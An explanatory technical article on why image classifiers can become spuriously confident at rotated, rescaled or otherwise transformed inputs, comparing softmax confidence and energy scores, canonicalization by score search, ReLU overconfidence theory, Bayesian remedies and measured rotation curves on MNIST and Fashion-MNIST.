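# Spurious confidence peaks of image classifiers under rotation and other input transformations

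## What confidence and energy measure when an image is transformed

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list. A simple formula converts these scores into confidences between 0 and 1. Rotating, resizing, slanting or shifting the image changes the confidence, usually lowering it, because training images tend to show objects upright, centred and at a similar size. At some settings of the transformation, however, confidence rises again, sometimes for the wrong class. A rise that nothing in the image justifies is a spurious confidence peak.

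In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) trained a small convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures in which shirts and trousers hang upright and shoes rest on their soles. When they rotated the test pictures, the network's average confidence over the whole test set rose again towards 90 degrees. To a person, a shirt on its side looks hardly more typical than one tilted by 60 degrees, and the training pictures showed neither. Schmidt and Stober attribute the rise to the clothes' shared alignment, which they say makes a sideways garment activate the network's detectors for horizontal edges. They suggest this in passing, without an experiment that isolates the effect.

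### Two scores from the same numbers

Inside the classifier, an encoder first turns the pixels into a feature vector, a list of numbers that reflect which edges, textures and shapes occur in the image. The last layer of the network then computes one number per class from that vector. These numbers are the logits. For an image $x$ and $K$ classes, write them $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and means little by itself. The softmax function makes probabilities of the logits by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

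$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, and the class it belongs to is the classifier's answer.

The energy score uses the same logits but skips the division. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a way to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Without the optional temperature setting in their formula, it is

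$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}$$

Energy is roughly minus the largest logit, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most $\log K$ for $K$ classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. It therefore tracks how strongly the network responds to the image, while confidence tracks how far the leading class is ahead of the others. Liu and colleagues derive that the logarithm of the confidence exactly equals the energy plus the largest logit. Adding the two cancels the overall level of the logits and leaves only the gaps between them.

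A classifier with two classes is enough to show how the scores come apart.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.982 | −5.02 |
| (9, 5) | 0.982 | −9.02 |
| (4.33, 4.33) | 0.500 | −5.02 |
| (5, 3) | 0.881 | −5.13 |
| (4, −1) | 0.993 | −4.01 |

The logits (5, 1) and (9, 5) have the same gap and therefore the same confidence, but their energies differ by 4. The tie at 4.33 has the same energy as (5, 1), although the classifier has no basis for choosing between the two classes. The last two rows matter most for transformed images. Suppose an image gives (5, 3) at one angle and (4, −1) at the next. Both logits have fallen, so by energy the image has become less familiar. But confidence has risen because the lower logit fell further than the higher one, so the two scores need not peak at the same angle.

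Liu and colleagues show the same thing with two real images. Their network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, gave a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, respectively.

Low energy is taken as a sign of familiarity partly by analogy with physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones, and partly because of how training works. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Liu and colleagues argue that the energy of training images falls overall because the correct class comes to dominate the sum. This is a tendency rather than a guarantee, because the usual training loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, depends only on the gaps between logits. The loss therefore doesn't fix the level of the energy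 on any image. Adding 4 to every logit of an image lowers its energy by 4 but leaves the loss unchanged.

Both numbers can serve as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which is meant to be higher for inputs unlike the training data. Energy can be used as it is, but confidence needs a minus sign. Liu and colleagues compared the two by setting each threshold so that 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images passed, then testing images from six other datasets. On average, 51 percent of these foreign images also passed with softmax confidence, compared with 33 percent with energy. This is decent evidence that energy detects foreign images better, though it was not better by every measure on every dataset. The result is much weaker evidence about rotation, because telling a house number from a frog is a different task from ranking thirty-six versions of the same frog by how typical they look.

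### From one image to a curve

The orbit of an image $x$ under a family of transformations $G$ is the set of all versions of the image that the family can produce, $\{g\cdot x : g\in G\}$, where $g\cdot x$ is the image after transformation $g$. For rotations, the orbit of a shirt picture contains the shirt at every angle. Plotting the confidence or energy of each member against the angle gives a score curve. Scaling, shearing or shifting the image also gives a curve, and varying two transformations at once gives a surface.

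The canonical pose is the point on the orbit where the object has the orientation, size and position in which that kind of object usually appears in the training data. Photographs from the internet mostly show objects upright, well lit and from a familiar side, a skew known as photographer's bias. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes the errors of large vision models on sideways objects to this bias. The canonical pose depends on the dataset, so a network trained on shirts photographed upside down would have the upside-down shirt as its canonical pose. Some objects, such as coins or scissors, may have no clear canonical pose.

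Softmax confidence is the score of the top class at each angle, and the top class can change as the image rotates. A confidence curve that dips and recovers may therefore show the score for "shirt" falling and then the score for "bag" rising, whereas a curve for one fixed class tracks only that class. When confidence is averaged over a test set, a peak may come from only two or three classes, and peaks at different angles in different images can cancel out. A coarse grid of angles may also miss a narrow peak.

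### When a peak is spurious

A local rise in confidence, or dip in energy, away from the canonical pose is a spurious peak if neither a symmetry of the image nor a real change of label explains it. A check on the pixels should also rule out changes introduced by the transformation itself, since all three causes can produce similar curves.

Rotating a picture of a circle about its centre leaves the picture, and therefore its score, unchanged. An equilateral triangle returns to itself every 120 degrees, so its score curve has three equal peaks. In group theory, the transformations that leave an image unchanged form its stabiliser. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes low points of a score that are linked by the stabiliser from those that no symmetry links. Linked low points do no harm to a classifier because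 they are the same picture, but with unlinked ones, two searches over the same orbit can end at different pictures. Exact symmetry forces peaks to equal height, so a second peak that is clearly lower than the upright one cannot come from exact symmetry, though it may come from a partial one. For example, a squarish handbag turned by 90 degrees still has much the same outline, but how much of a rise in the score this explains is a matter of degree.

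Rotating an image sometimes changes its correct label. A 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier that labels it 9 with high confidence is correct. For this reason, Schmidt and Stober removed the class 9 from all their experiments on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They also describe a heavily distorted digit that could reasonably be read as either a 5 or a 9. Judging whether a confidence peak for 9 is an error on such an image requires first deciding which label is correct.

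The remaining cause is resampling. After a 30-degree rotation, the old pixels no longer line up with the new grid, so software has to compute each new pixel from nearby old ones. Schmidt and Stober used bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which softens edges. They filled the parts of the new frame that lay outside the old one with zeros, which appear black. These corners hardly show on the black background of Fashion-MNIST, but on a photograph they form dark triangles. A network can react to the blur and the triangles independently of the pose. Lindner and colleagues had this problem when they trained a network to score how well a pose suited the classifier. To keep it from relying on traces of interpolation, they also rotated and shifted the untransformed images very slightly, and randomly blurred or sharpened both transformed and untransformed images.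 They had no equally simple fix for the filled corners.

*Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022) notes that rotations by multiples of 90 degrees map the pixel grid onto itself. The pixels of a square image only change places, with no averaging and no empty corners, so blur cannot be what raises the confidence at exactly 90 degrees on Fashion-MNIST. Blur could still account for part of the curve's shape. Edges are softer at 45 degrees than at 90, and if softness alone lowers confidence, the curve will dip between 0 and 90 degrees and recover at 90 however the network responds to the pose. A fair comparison would blur the images at 0 and 90 degrees to match the rest. Another option is to avoid pixels, as Lindner and colleagues did when they converted one dataset of sketches into sequences of pen positions, which rotate without interpolation.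 Resizing rarely offers a setting as free of artifacts as the quarter turn, so peaks along a scale axis are harder to interpret.

### How a peak leads to a wrong decision

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold, and hand the rest to a person or a slower method. A confident error on a rotated image passes this check. In *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020), a handwritten 1 rotated by 90 degrees was classified as a 7 with 99 percent softmax confidence. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a standard network classified a rotated 9 as a 5 with 98.8 percent confidence, and a rotated 1 as a 2 with 100 percent. All three errors would have passed a 95 percent threshold. A different kind of network in the latter work classified the rotated 9 correctly with 69.9 percent confidence, so the digit was still legible. These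 hand-picked single readings show that a classifier can be confident and wrong at one angle, but showing a peak would also require the lower confidence values on either side.

The other decision at risk is the choice of a pose. Canonicalization means transforming an input to a canonical pose before classifying it, and a common way to do so is to search the orbit for the version with the best score. In symbols, one computes

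$$g^{*}=\arg\min_{g\in G} S(g\cdot x)$$

where $S$ is an OOD score such as the energy, and passes $g^{*}\cdot x$ to the classifier. The attraction is that neither the score nor the classifier has to be insensitive to rotation. An upright shirt and a sideways shirt have the same orbit, so a search over all of it finds the same lowest point and the classifier receives the same picture both times. This holds exactly only if the transformation is reversible and the lowest point is unique up to symmetry; on a pixel grid it holds approximately. Nor does the same picture each time mean the right picture. Singhal and colleagues list what accuracy requires in addition: at least one version on the orbit must resemble the training data, such versions must score lower than the unfamiliar ones, and the classifier must work best on them. A spurious peak in confidence, or the matching dip in energy, breaks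 the middle condition if it beats the canonical pose. The search then returns the sideways shirt every time, with perfect consistency.

Choosing an image's orientation by confidence can make predictions worse when the image is already upright. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (Li, Armstrong and Xu, 2026) reports this effect in small ensembles of decision trees rather than a neural network. The trees predicted the perimeter of a handwritten digit, which rotation doesn't change. At test time, a search tried five orientations between −40 and 40 degrees and kept the one with the largest margins from the trees' decision boundaries, a stand-in for confidence. The search cut the full model's mean absolute error from 0.146 to 0.126 for digits rotated by −60 degrees, but raised it from 0.061 to 0.111 for upright digits. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to a score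 that can "spuriously favor nonzero rotations". They ran the experiment once, with three trees, and inferred the bad choices from the errors without plotting the score against the angle, so the result illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it reliably.

How much harm a peak does depends on its height and on the procedure. An exhaustive search selects only the highest peak, so a lower one at 90 degrees does not affect the result. A confidence threshold accepts any peak that exceeds it, and a search that moves in small steps from a starting pose may stop at a minor one. In searches that fix one transformation after another, a wrong early choice can also gain confidence at each later step, a weakness Schmidt and Stober concede in their own method. Their example is a slice of pizza pasted onto a lakeside scene. After the first step, the two remaining candidates were "lakeside" and "pizza";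 the second step refined the lakeside candidate and changed the pizza candidate to "drilling platform".

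## Theory: why a score can rise away from the training pose

Standard training adjusts a classifier's scores on the training images only. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is an average over those $n$ images:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct class of image $x_i$. If every shirt in the training set is upright, no term of the sum contains a sideways shirt. The network still scores a sideways shirt, because it applies the same weights to every image. That score is a by-product of fitting the upright clothes, and nothing in the loss makes it fall as the shirt turns.

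Adding loss terms for other images helps, but the effect may not extend far beyond those images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 while also penalising its confidence on images of smoothed noise. Average confidence on new noise images fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes. On images of house numbers it fell from 0.800 to 0.327, but on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other objects, it fell only from 0.764 to 0.761. A search that could change each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, still found images with an average confidence of 0.985. Hein and colleagues did not test rotated images, but there is little reason to expect a constraint on upright images to carry over to sideways ones.

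### Reading the classifier as an energy-based model

The case for treating low energy as familiarity rests on a reinterpretation of the logits. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, define a joint probability of image and class by

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes all probabilities add up to 1. Summing over the classes gives the probability density of the image alone:

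$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

On this reading, the energy of each rotated image in an orbit is its negative log-density plus a constant. If the density were accurate, a sideways shirt would have high energy, because the training data contain no sideways shirts.

Ordinary training doesn't make the density right, because the loss doesn't constrain the level of the energy. Adding the same amount $c(x)$ to every logit changes the energy to $E(x)-c(x)$ but leaves the loss unchanged, even if $c(x)$ differs from image to image. So for every trained classifier there is another with identical answers and confidences whose energy dips at 90 degrees, or at any other angle. In real networks $c(x)$ isn't random, but the loss gives no reason to expect it to follow the density.

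Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. Their argument from the training steps supports only the narrower claim that energy tends to fall on training images. Each step pushes logit $j$ in proportion to $1-p_j$ if $j$ is the correct class and $-p_j$ otherwise, and these pushes add up to zero. If the logits of a single image could move freely, the step would change its energy by

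$$\Delta E\approx-\eta\Big(p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j^2\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The bracket is never negative when the correct class already leads, so the energy falls or stays put. For a misclassified image with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the bracket is −0.48 and the energy rises. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the push dies away. None of this involves an image outside the training set.

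Both groups change the training to gain more control over the energy. Grathwohl and colleagues add a term that raises the density of training images and lowers the density of images sampled from the model itself. Liu and colleagues penalise training images whose energy is too high and images from a large outside collection whose energy is too low. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, this penalty reduced the average share of foreign images accepted from 33 to 3 percent. Such a large reduction suggests that ordinary training had left the energy of foreign images mostly unconstrained.

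Even training a model to estimate density does not guarantee that it will score unfamiliar images lower. Grathwohl and colleagues report that Glow, a model built to compute the density of images, gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a higher density than an image of a house number in only about 5 percent of pairs, although it was trained on CIFAR-10. Their own model did so in 67 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

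The shape of the orbit can also create extra minima. Lindner and colleagues point out that a score may be convex (bowl-shaped) as a function of the image and still have several minima as a function of the transformation. For example, suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, $x_1=\cos\theta$ and $x_2=\sin\theta$, and the score is $2x_1^2+x_2^2$. Over all pairs of numbers, this score has a single minimum, at $(0,0)$. As $\theta$ varies, the score equals $1+\cos^2\theta$, which has minima at 90 and 270 degrees. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat the idea that a minimum recovers the canonical pose as a hypothesis to test.

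### A logit as a length and an angle

The last layer of most classifiers computes each logit by multiplying the feature vector $h(x)$ by a weight vector $w_k$ for the class and adding a constant, the bias $b_k$. The product of two vectors depends on their lengths and on the angle between them:

$$f_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h(x)\rVert\cos\varphi_k(x)+b_k$$

Here $\varphi_k(x)$ is the angle between the features and the weights of class $k$. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so as an image rotates, the logit of class $k$ can rise only because the feature vector gets longer or turns towards the weights of that class.

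The two changes affect the scores differently. This constructed case has two classes, no biases, and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, so the logits equal the features.

| Features | Length | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.881, first class | −3.13 |
| (6, 2), twice as long | 6.32 | 0.982, first class | −6.02 |
| (3.16, 0), turned towards the first class | 3.16 | 0.959, first class | −3.20 |
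| (1, 3), turned towards the second class | 3.16 | 0.881, second class | −3.13 |

Doubling the vector's length doubles the gap between the logits, which raises confidence, and nearly doubles the magnitude of the energy. Turning the vector towards the first class also raises confidence considerably but hardly changes the energy. In the last row, confidence and energy return to their starting values, but the predicted class is different.

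Without biases, lengthening the feature vector never lowers the confidence, but it can raise the energy. If the logits go from (−1, −3) to (−2, −6), the confidence again rises from 0.881 to 0.982, and the energy from 0.87 to 1.98.

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che et al., 2024) shows that when there are more features than classes, the feature vector can move in some directions without changing any logit, and so without changing either score. These directions form the null space of the last layer. With 512 features and ten classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions. Moving in these directions can lengthen the feature vector while its cosines with the class weights shrink in proportion, so length alone doesn't predict the score. Equal energies at 0 and 90 degrees also don't show that the encoder represents the two images alike.

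Outside the null space, some feature directions affect the logits much less than others. Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that the smallest change in the logits is proportional to the last layer's least singular value, which measures the layer's response in its least sensitive direction. They tried a smaller feature space and penalties that raise this value. In one comparison, on a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, their changes lowered the share of foreign images accepted as familiar from about 40 to 36 percent. They did not examine how features move when an image rotates.

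### A constructed example with two edge detectors

The next example was made up to show the mechanism. A network has two features, one for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. Upright images of class A contain only horizontal edges, and upright images of class B only vertical ones. When an image of class A rotates by an angle $\theta$, the first feature is $\cos^2\theta$ and the second $\sin^2\theta$. The logits are

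$$f_A=6\cos^2\theta,\qquad f_B=4\sin^2\theta$$

| Angle | Logit A | Logit B | Log-sum-exp (minus energy) | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.998 | A |
| 30° | 4.5 | 1 | 4.53 | 0.971 | A |
| 45° | 3 | 2 | 3.31 | 0.731 | A |
| 60° | 1.5 | 3 | 3.20 | 0.818 | B |
| 90° | 0 | 4 | 4.02 | 0.982 | B |

Both scores, confidence and energy, get worse up to about 50 degrees and then improve. Confidence is lowest at 51 degrees, where the logits tie, and energy is highest at 53. At 90 degrees the network chooses the wrong class with 98 percent confidence.

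As an image of class A rotates, the length of its feature vector falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.71 at 45 and returns to 1 at 90. The vector's direction changes from that of class A's weight vector to that of class B's. At 90 degrees the features are identical to those of an upright image of class B, so the network cannot distinguish the two and gives the response that would be correct for an upright B.

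Searching the whole orbit would still find the upright pose, because 6.00 is greater than 4.02. But if the weight of 4 were 7, the log-sum-exp at 90 degrees would be 7.00 and the search would return the sideways image. Training does nothing to prevent this, because a larger weight lowers the loss on upright images of B and has no effect on upright images of A, whose vertical-edge feature is zero.

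This is a simplified version of the mechanism that Schmidt and Stober suggest for the rise on Fashion-MNIST. They also suggest, more generally, that a network distorts the orbit while encoding it unless training or design prevents this, so the energy fluctuates along the orbit. That would explain an uneven curve, but not why it rises at 90 degrees in particular. The edge explanation does account for that rise, though a real encoder has hundreds of features, many of which could separate a sideways shirt from an upright bag.

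### What mirror symmetry implies

One feature of the average curve follows without knowing anything about edges or weights. Let $M$ flip an image left to right and $R_\theta$ rotate it by $\theta$. Flipping reverses the sense of a rotation, so $MR_{-\theta}=R_{\theta}M$. Suppose the score $s$ is the same for every image and its mirror image, and flipping the whole dataset leaves the distribution of its images unchanged. Then the average score $A(\theta)$ satisfies

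$$A(-\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,[s(R_{-\theta}x)]=\mathbb{E}\,[s(MR_{-\theta}x)]=\mathbb{E}\,[s(R_{\theta}Mx)]=\mathbb{E}\,[s(R_{\theta}x)]=A(\theta)$$

The second step uses the symmetry of the classifier, and the fourth uses the symmetry of the data. The average curve is therefore even, meaning symmetric about 0 degrees. Because it repeats every 360 degrees, it is also symmetric about 180 degrees. A smooth curve has zero slope at any point of symmetry like this, so the average is stationary at both 0 and 180 degrees.

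That still allows either a peak or a trough at 180 degrees. For example, the curve $a\cos\theta+b\cos2\theta$ with positive $a$ and $b$ is even and has its highest point at 0. Its second derivative at 180 degrees is $a-4b$, so it has a trough there if $b$ is less than a quarter of $a$ and a second peak if $b$ is larger. A fairly weak response that repeats every half turn, such as that of a detector for horizontal edges, is enough to produce a peak for upside-down images.

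The argument shows only that the averages at 90 and 270 degrees are equal, not that the curve is stationary at either angle. If rotating every image by 180 degrees also leaves the dataset's distribution unchanged, as might be roughly true of aerial photographs, the average curve repeats every 180 degrees. Together with the mirror symmetry, this makes the curve stationary at 90 degrees as well.

Neither condition holds exactly in practice. Most handwritten digits are no longer digits when mirrored, and a set of shoes that all point the same way isn't mirror-symmetric either. Training on randomly mirrored images encourages a classifier to treat mirror images alike but doesn't force it to. The curve for a single image of an asymmetric object can also be asymmetric, even if the average curve is symmetric.

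The score curve may also fail to be smooth. Under bilinear interpolation, turning an image away from a multiple of 90 degrees blurs it in proportion to the size of the turn, in either direction. This can give the curve a sharp point at 0, 90 or 180 degrees instead of a rounded peak. The curve is still symmetric about that angle, but its slope there is undefined.

### Confidence without limit when pixel values grow

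Hein and colleagues prove that confidence rises far from the training data for a large family of networks, those that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The transformation is contrast scaling, which multiplies every pixel value by the same number $\alpha$ without changing the size of the picture. The proof has four steps.

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a chain of linear operations, so its logits are $f(x)=Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and each applies on a convex region with flat sides. A function of this kind is piecewise affine.
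2. As $\alpha$ increases, the scaled image $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and return to it. With only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and remain there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$. Its lead over any other class $l$ is $\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x$ plus a constant, which grows steadily with $\alpha$.
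4. The confidence is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}e^{-\alpha (v_k-v_l)\cdot x-(a_k-a_l)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum tends to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem does not cover networks in which two classes have identical rows in an outer region, or a negligible set of images for which two classes tie. Dividing all logits by a fixed temperature, a common way to soften confidence, only delays the rise. Energy, by contrast, is close to $-\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)-a_k$ in the last region, so energy falls without limit when $v_k\cdot x$ is positive and rises without limit when $v_k\cdot x$ is negative.

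The growth of confidence is a property of the architecture. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training images, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

Contrast scaling acts mainly on the length of the feature vector. An encoder built from ReLU units is piecewise affine, so as the contrast factor $\alpha$ grows, the feature vector ordinarily lengthens in proportion to $\alpha$ while its angle settles to a fixed value. A quarter turn rearranges the pixels without scaling their values, so the theorem does not predict a peak at 90 degrees.

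The theorem also doesn't apply directly to ordinary images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues measured how much this matters by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled images back to the permitted range, producing valid images with high contrast. The MNIST network was still more than 95 percent confident on 98.7 percent of these images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9 percent. Overconfidence therefore does occur within the permitted range, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

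Training can raise the factor at which the effect appears. When Hein and colleagues penalised the highest confidence they could find near each noise image, the median factor for CIFAR-10 rose to 45.3, and the share of confident answers on clipped images fell to 3.4 percent.

The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with average or max pooling, but not layer normalisation, which is common in vision transformers. Layer normalisation divides the activations of each image by their own spread, so it isn't piecewise affine, and multiplying its input by ten leaves its output almost unchanged. If it is the last layer of the encoder, the feature vector has a maximum length, and the confidence has a ceiling below 1. Batch normalisation at test time uses averages stored during training, which makes it affine, so the proof still applies.

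### The Bayesian reply

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trace the problem to the use of a single set of weights. Many slightly different weights would fit the training data about as well, and they disagree more as the features grow. The proposed remedy replaces the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and averages the predictions. For two classes, the averaged confidence is approximately the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$ of

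$$z=\frac{\mu\cdot h}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,h^{\top}\Sigma h}}$$

The numerator is the usual logit and grows in proportion to the length of $h$. For long vectors the denominator grows at the same rate, so $z$ levels off and the confidence stays below 1. For example, if the logit's mean and standard deviation grow equally fast, the confidence approaches 0.83.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 98.9 to 50.6 percent, close to the two-class minimum of 50. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3 to 76.4 percent.

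The proof covers only two classes, and the results with ten classes were mixed. With pixel values multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered confidence from 98.7 to 17.4 percent for a CIFAR-10 network but only from 100.0 to 99.9 percent for an MNIST network. A version that treats the weights of all layers as uncertain, which needs more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6 percent.

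The ceiling may also be close to 1. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) therefore adds another source of uncertainty, whose variance grows with the cube of $\alpha$. This variance outgrows the logits, so the confidence falls until every class has the same probability. This proof covers any number of classes.

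Neither method is likely to remove a peak like the one in the two-detector example. At 90 degrees the features there match those of an upright image of class B, so the last-layer method would be as certain as it is about class B. In the two-class approximation it also doesn't move the decision boundary, so it can't correct a wrong answer. The basic form of the later method adds up a separate amount of variance for each pixel value, and a quarter turn doesn't change that total if all pixels share the same centring. The last-layer method could still lower a peak whose features point in a direction that training left uncertain.

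### Where a peak falls

These arguments show that a score can rise away from the training pose, but not where it will rise in a given network. In the two-detector example, the peak lies at 90 degrees because the two features respond to edges at right angles. If the second feature instead responds most strongly when the image has turned by 45 degrees, the logit of B becomes $4\cos^2(\theta-45^\circ)$. Confidence then reaches its peak of 0.93, for the wrong class, at 73 degrees, while the energy keeps rising past that angle and shows no dip. This network treats an image and its mirror image differently, so the mirror argument doesn't apply to it. Finding the peaks of a trained network requires measuring its score curves.

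## Measured curves of confidence against rotation angle

### The rise at 90 degrees on Fashion-MNIST

Schmidt and Stober's Fashion-MNIST experiment is the most direct measurement of a rise in confidence at a quarter turn. Their network had three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 16 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. They trained it for five epochs on upright images.

They compared three scores, none of which is the softmax confidence. The first is the negative energy. For the second, they ran the network many times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units on each pass, averaged the class probabilities, and took minus the entropy of that average. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

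$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 3.32 bits when ten classes share it equally. Both scores rose towards the ends of the tested range, most clearly for rotation, where Schmidt and Stober place the rise at 90 degrees. They call such rises "confidence anomalies". Their third score, based on the curvature of a smoothed energy curve, was more stable, but they also padded the ends of the curve in a way that lowers the score at those ends.

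If the tested range ended at 90 degrees, the curve shows a rise up to that angle but not the later fall needed to make it a peak. The mirror argument doesn't establish that fall, since it guarantees zero slope in the average curve only at 0 and 180 degrees. Schmidt and Stober also plot each score as the probability that a version is the canonical one. The plot therefore compares angles with one another and doesn't show whether the classifier would pass a 95 percent confidence threshold on a sideways shirt.

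Schmidt and Stober didn't test their explanation of the rise, which relies on horizontal-edge detectors. They report no filter activations for the rotated clothes, no breakdown of the rise by class, and no comparison with a network trained on clothes in other poses. The breakdown by class would be the easiest to produce. Trousers on their side have long horizontal edges, as do the soles of upright shoes, so the explanation suggests that sideways trousers should score higher for the shoe classes. If their score for "trousers" recovered instead, the explanation would be incomplete.

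### One handwritten digit, turned step by step

Researchers had noticed confident errors on rotated digits years earlier, usually while testing a new measure of uncertainty. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and used it to classify a series of twelve rotated images of the same handwritten 1. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. Gal and Ghahramani number the images but do not give their angles.

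Gal and Ghahramani then classified each image 100 times with dropout switched on. For the two images classified as 5, the logits varied so much between passes that the ranges of competing classes overlapped, and the softmax probability could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Dropout did not correct the wrong answer, but it showed that the answer was unstable. They suggest that a system should ask a person for the label in such a case. They discuss only the images classified as 5, so it is less clear how well dropout flagged the later images classified as 7.

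In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) rotated an image of the digit 1 counterclockwise from 0 to 180 degrees and classified it with LeNet. With the usual softmax output, the network classified the digit correctly at small angles, as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees, and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees. The probabilities of these wrong answers were "quite high". A curve of only the top probability would not show these two changes of class.

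Their proposed network replaces the softmax with an output $e_k\ge 0$ for each class, which they treat as the amount of evidence for it. With $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ and the overall uncertainty are

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_i+1)$$

If one of ten classes has 40 units of evidence and the others have none, that class gets a probability of 0.82 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence, every class has a probability of 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1. Softmax can't represent this difference directly, because its output depends only on the gaps between logits. Training rewards evidence for the correct class and penalises misleading evidence for the others.

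When the 1 was rotated past about 50 degrees, the evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply and its uncertainty rose, just before the softmax network began to classify the digit as a 2. As with energy, the training loss did not require this behavior on rotated digits.

The wrong classes differ between studies. At 90 degrees, the network of Sensoy and colleagues classified a 1 as a 2, while the LeNet in *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* classified one as a 7. (That paper's proposed uncertainty measure placed the same image between a 7 and a 4.) Both groups used the same architecture and the same set of digits, so the difference must come from something else, such as the slant of the particular 1, the direction of the turn or the random starting weights. Neither group varied these separately. Such disagreement would be roughly expected if training on upright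 digits leaves the scores of rotated ones largely unconstrained. Both groups chose their images to illustrate a method, so these cases can't show how common such peaks are.

### Averages over the whole digit set

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, rotated the whole MNIST test set in steps of 15 degrees up to 180. They compared an ordinary LeNet with several alternatives:

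- temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on upright digits
- dropout at test time
- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for every weight
- versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer

Accuracy fell under rotation by such similar amounts for all the methods that Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to tell them apart. The Brier score showed clearer differences. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. With ten classes, a wrong answer at 99 percent confidence scores about 0.2, and an even spread over all classes scores 0.09. A method can therefore score better than another without classifying more digits correctly, by being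 less confident in its errors.

Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on upright digits but by far the best Brier score under large shifts. It was less confident overall, and its confident answers were more often correct. Temperature scaling did worse on shifted digits than every other method except the ordinary network. Ovadia and colleagues don't break the errors down by class, so we can't tell from their averages which wrong digits gained confidence at which angle.

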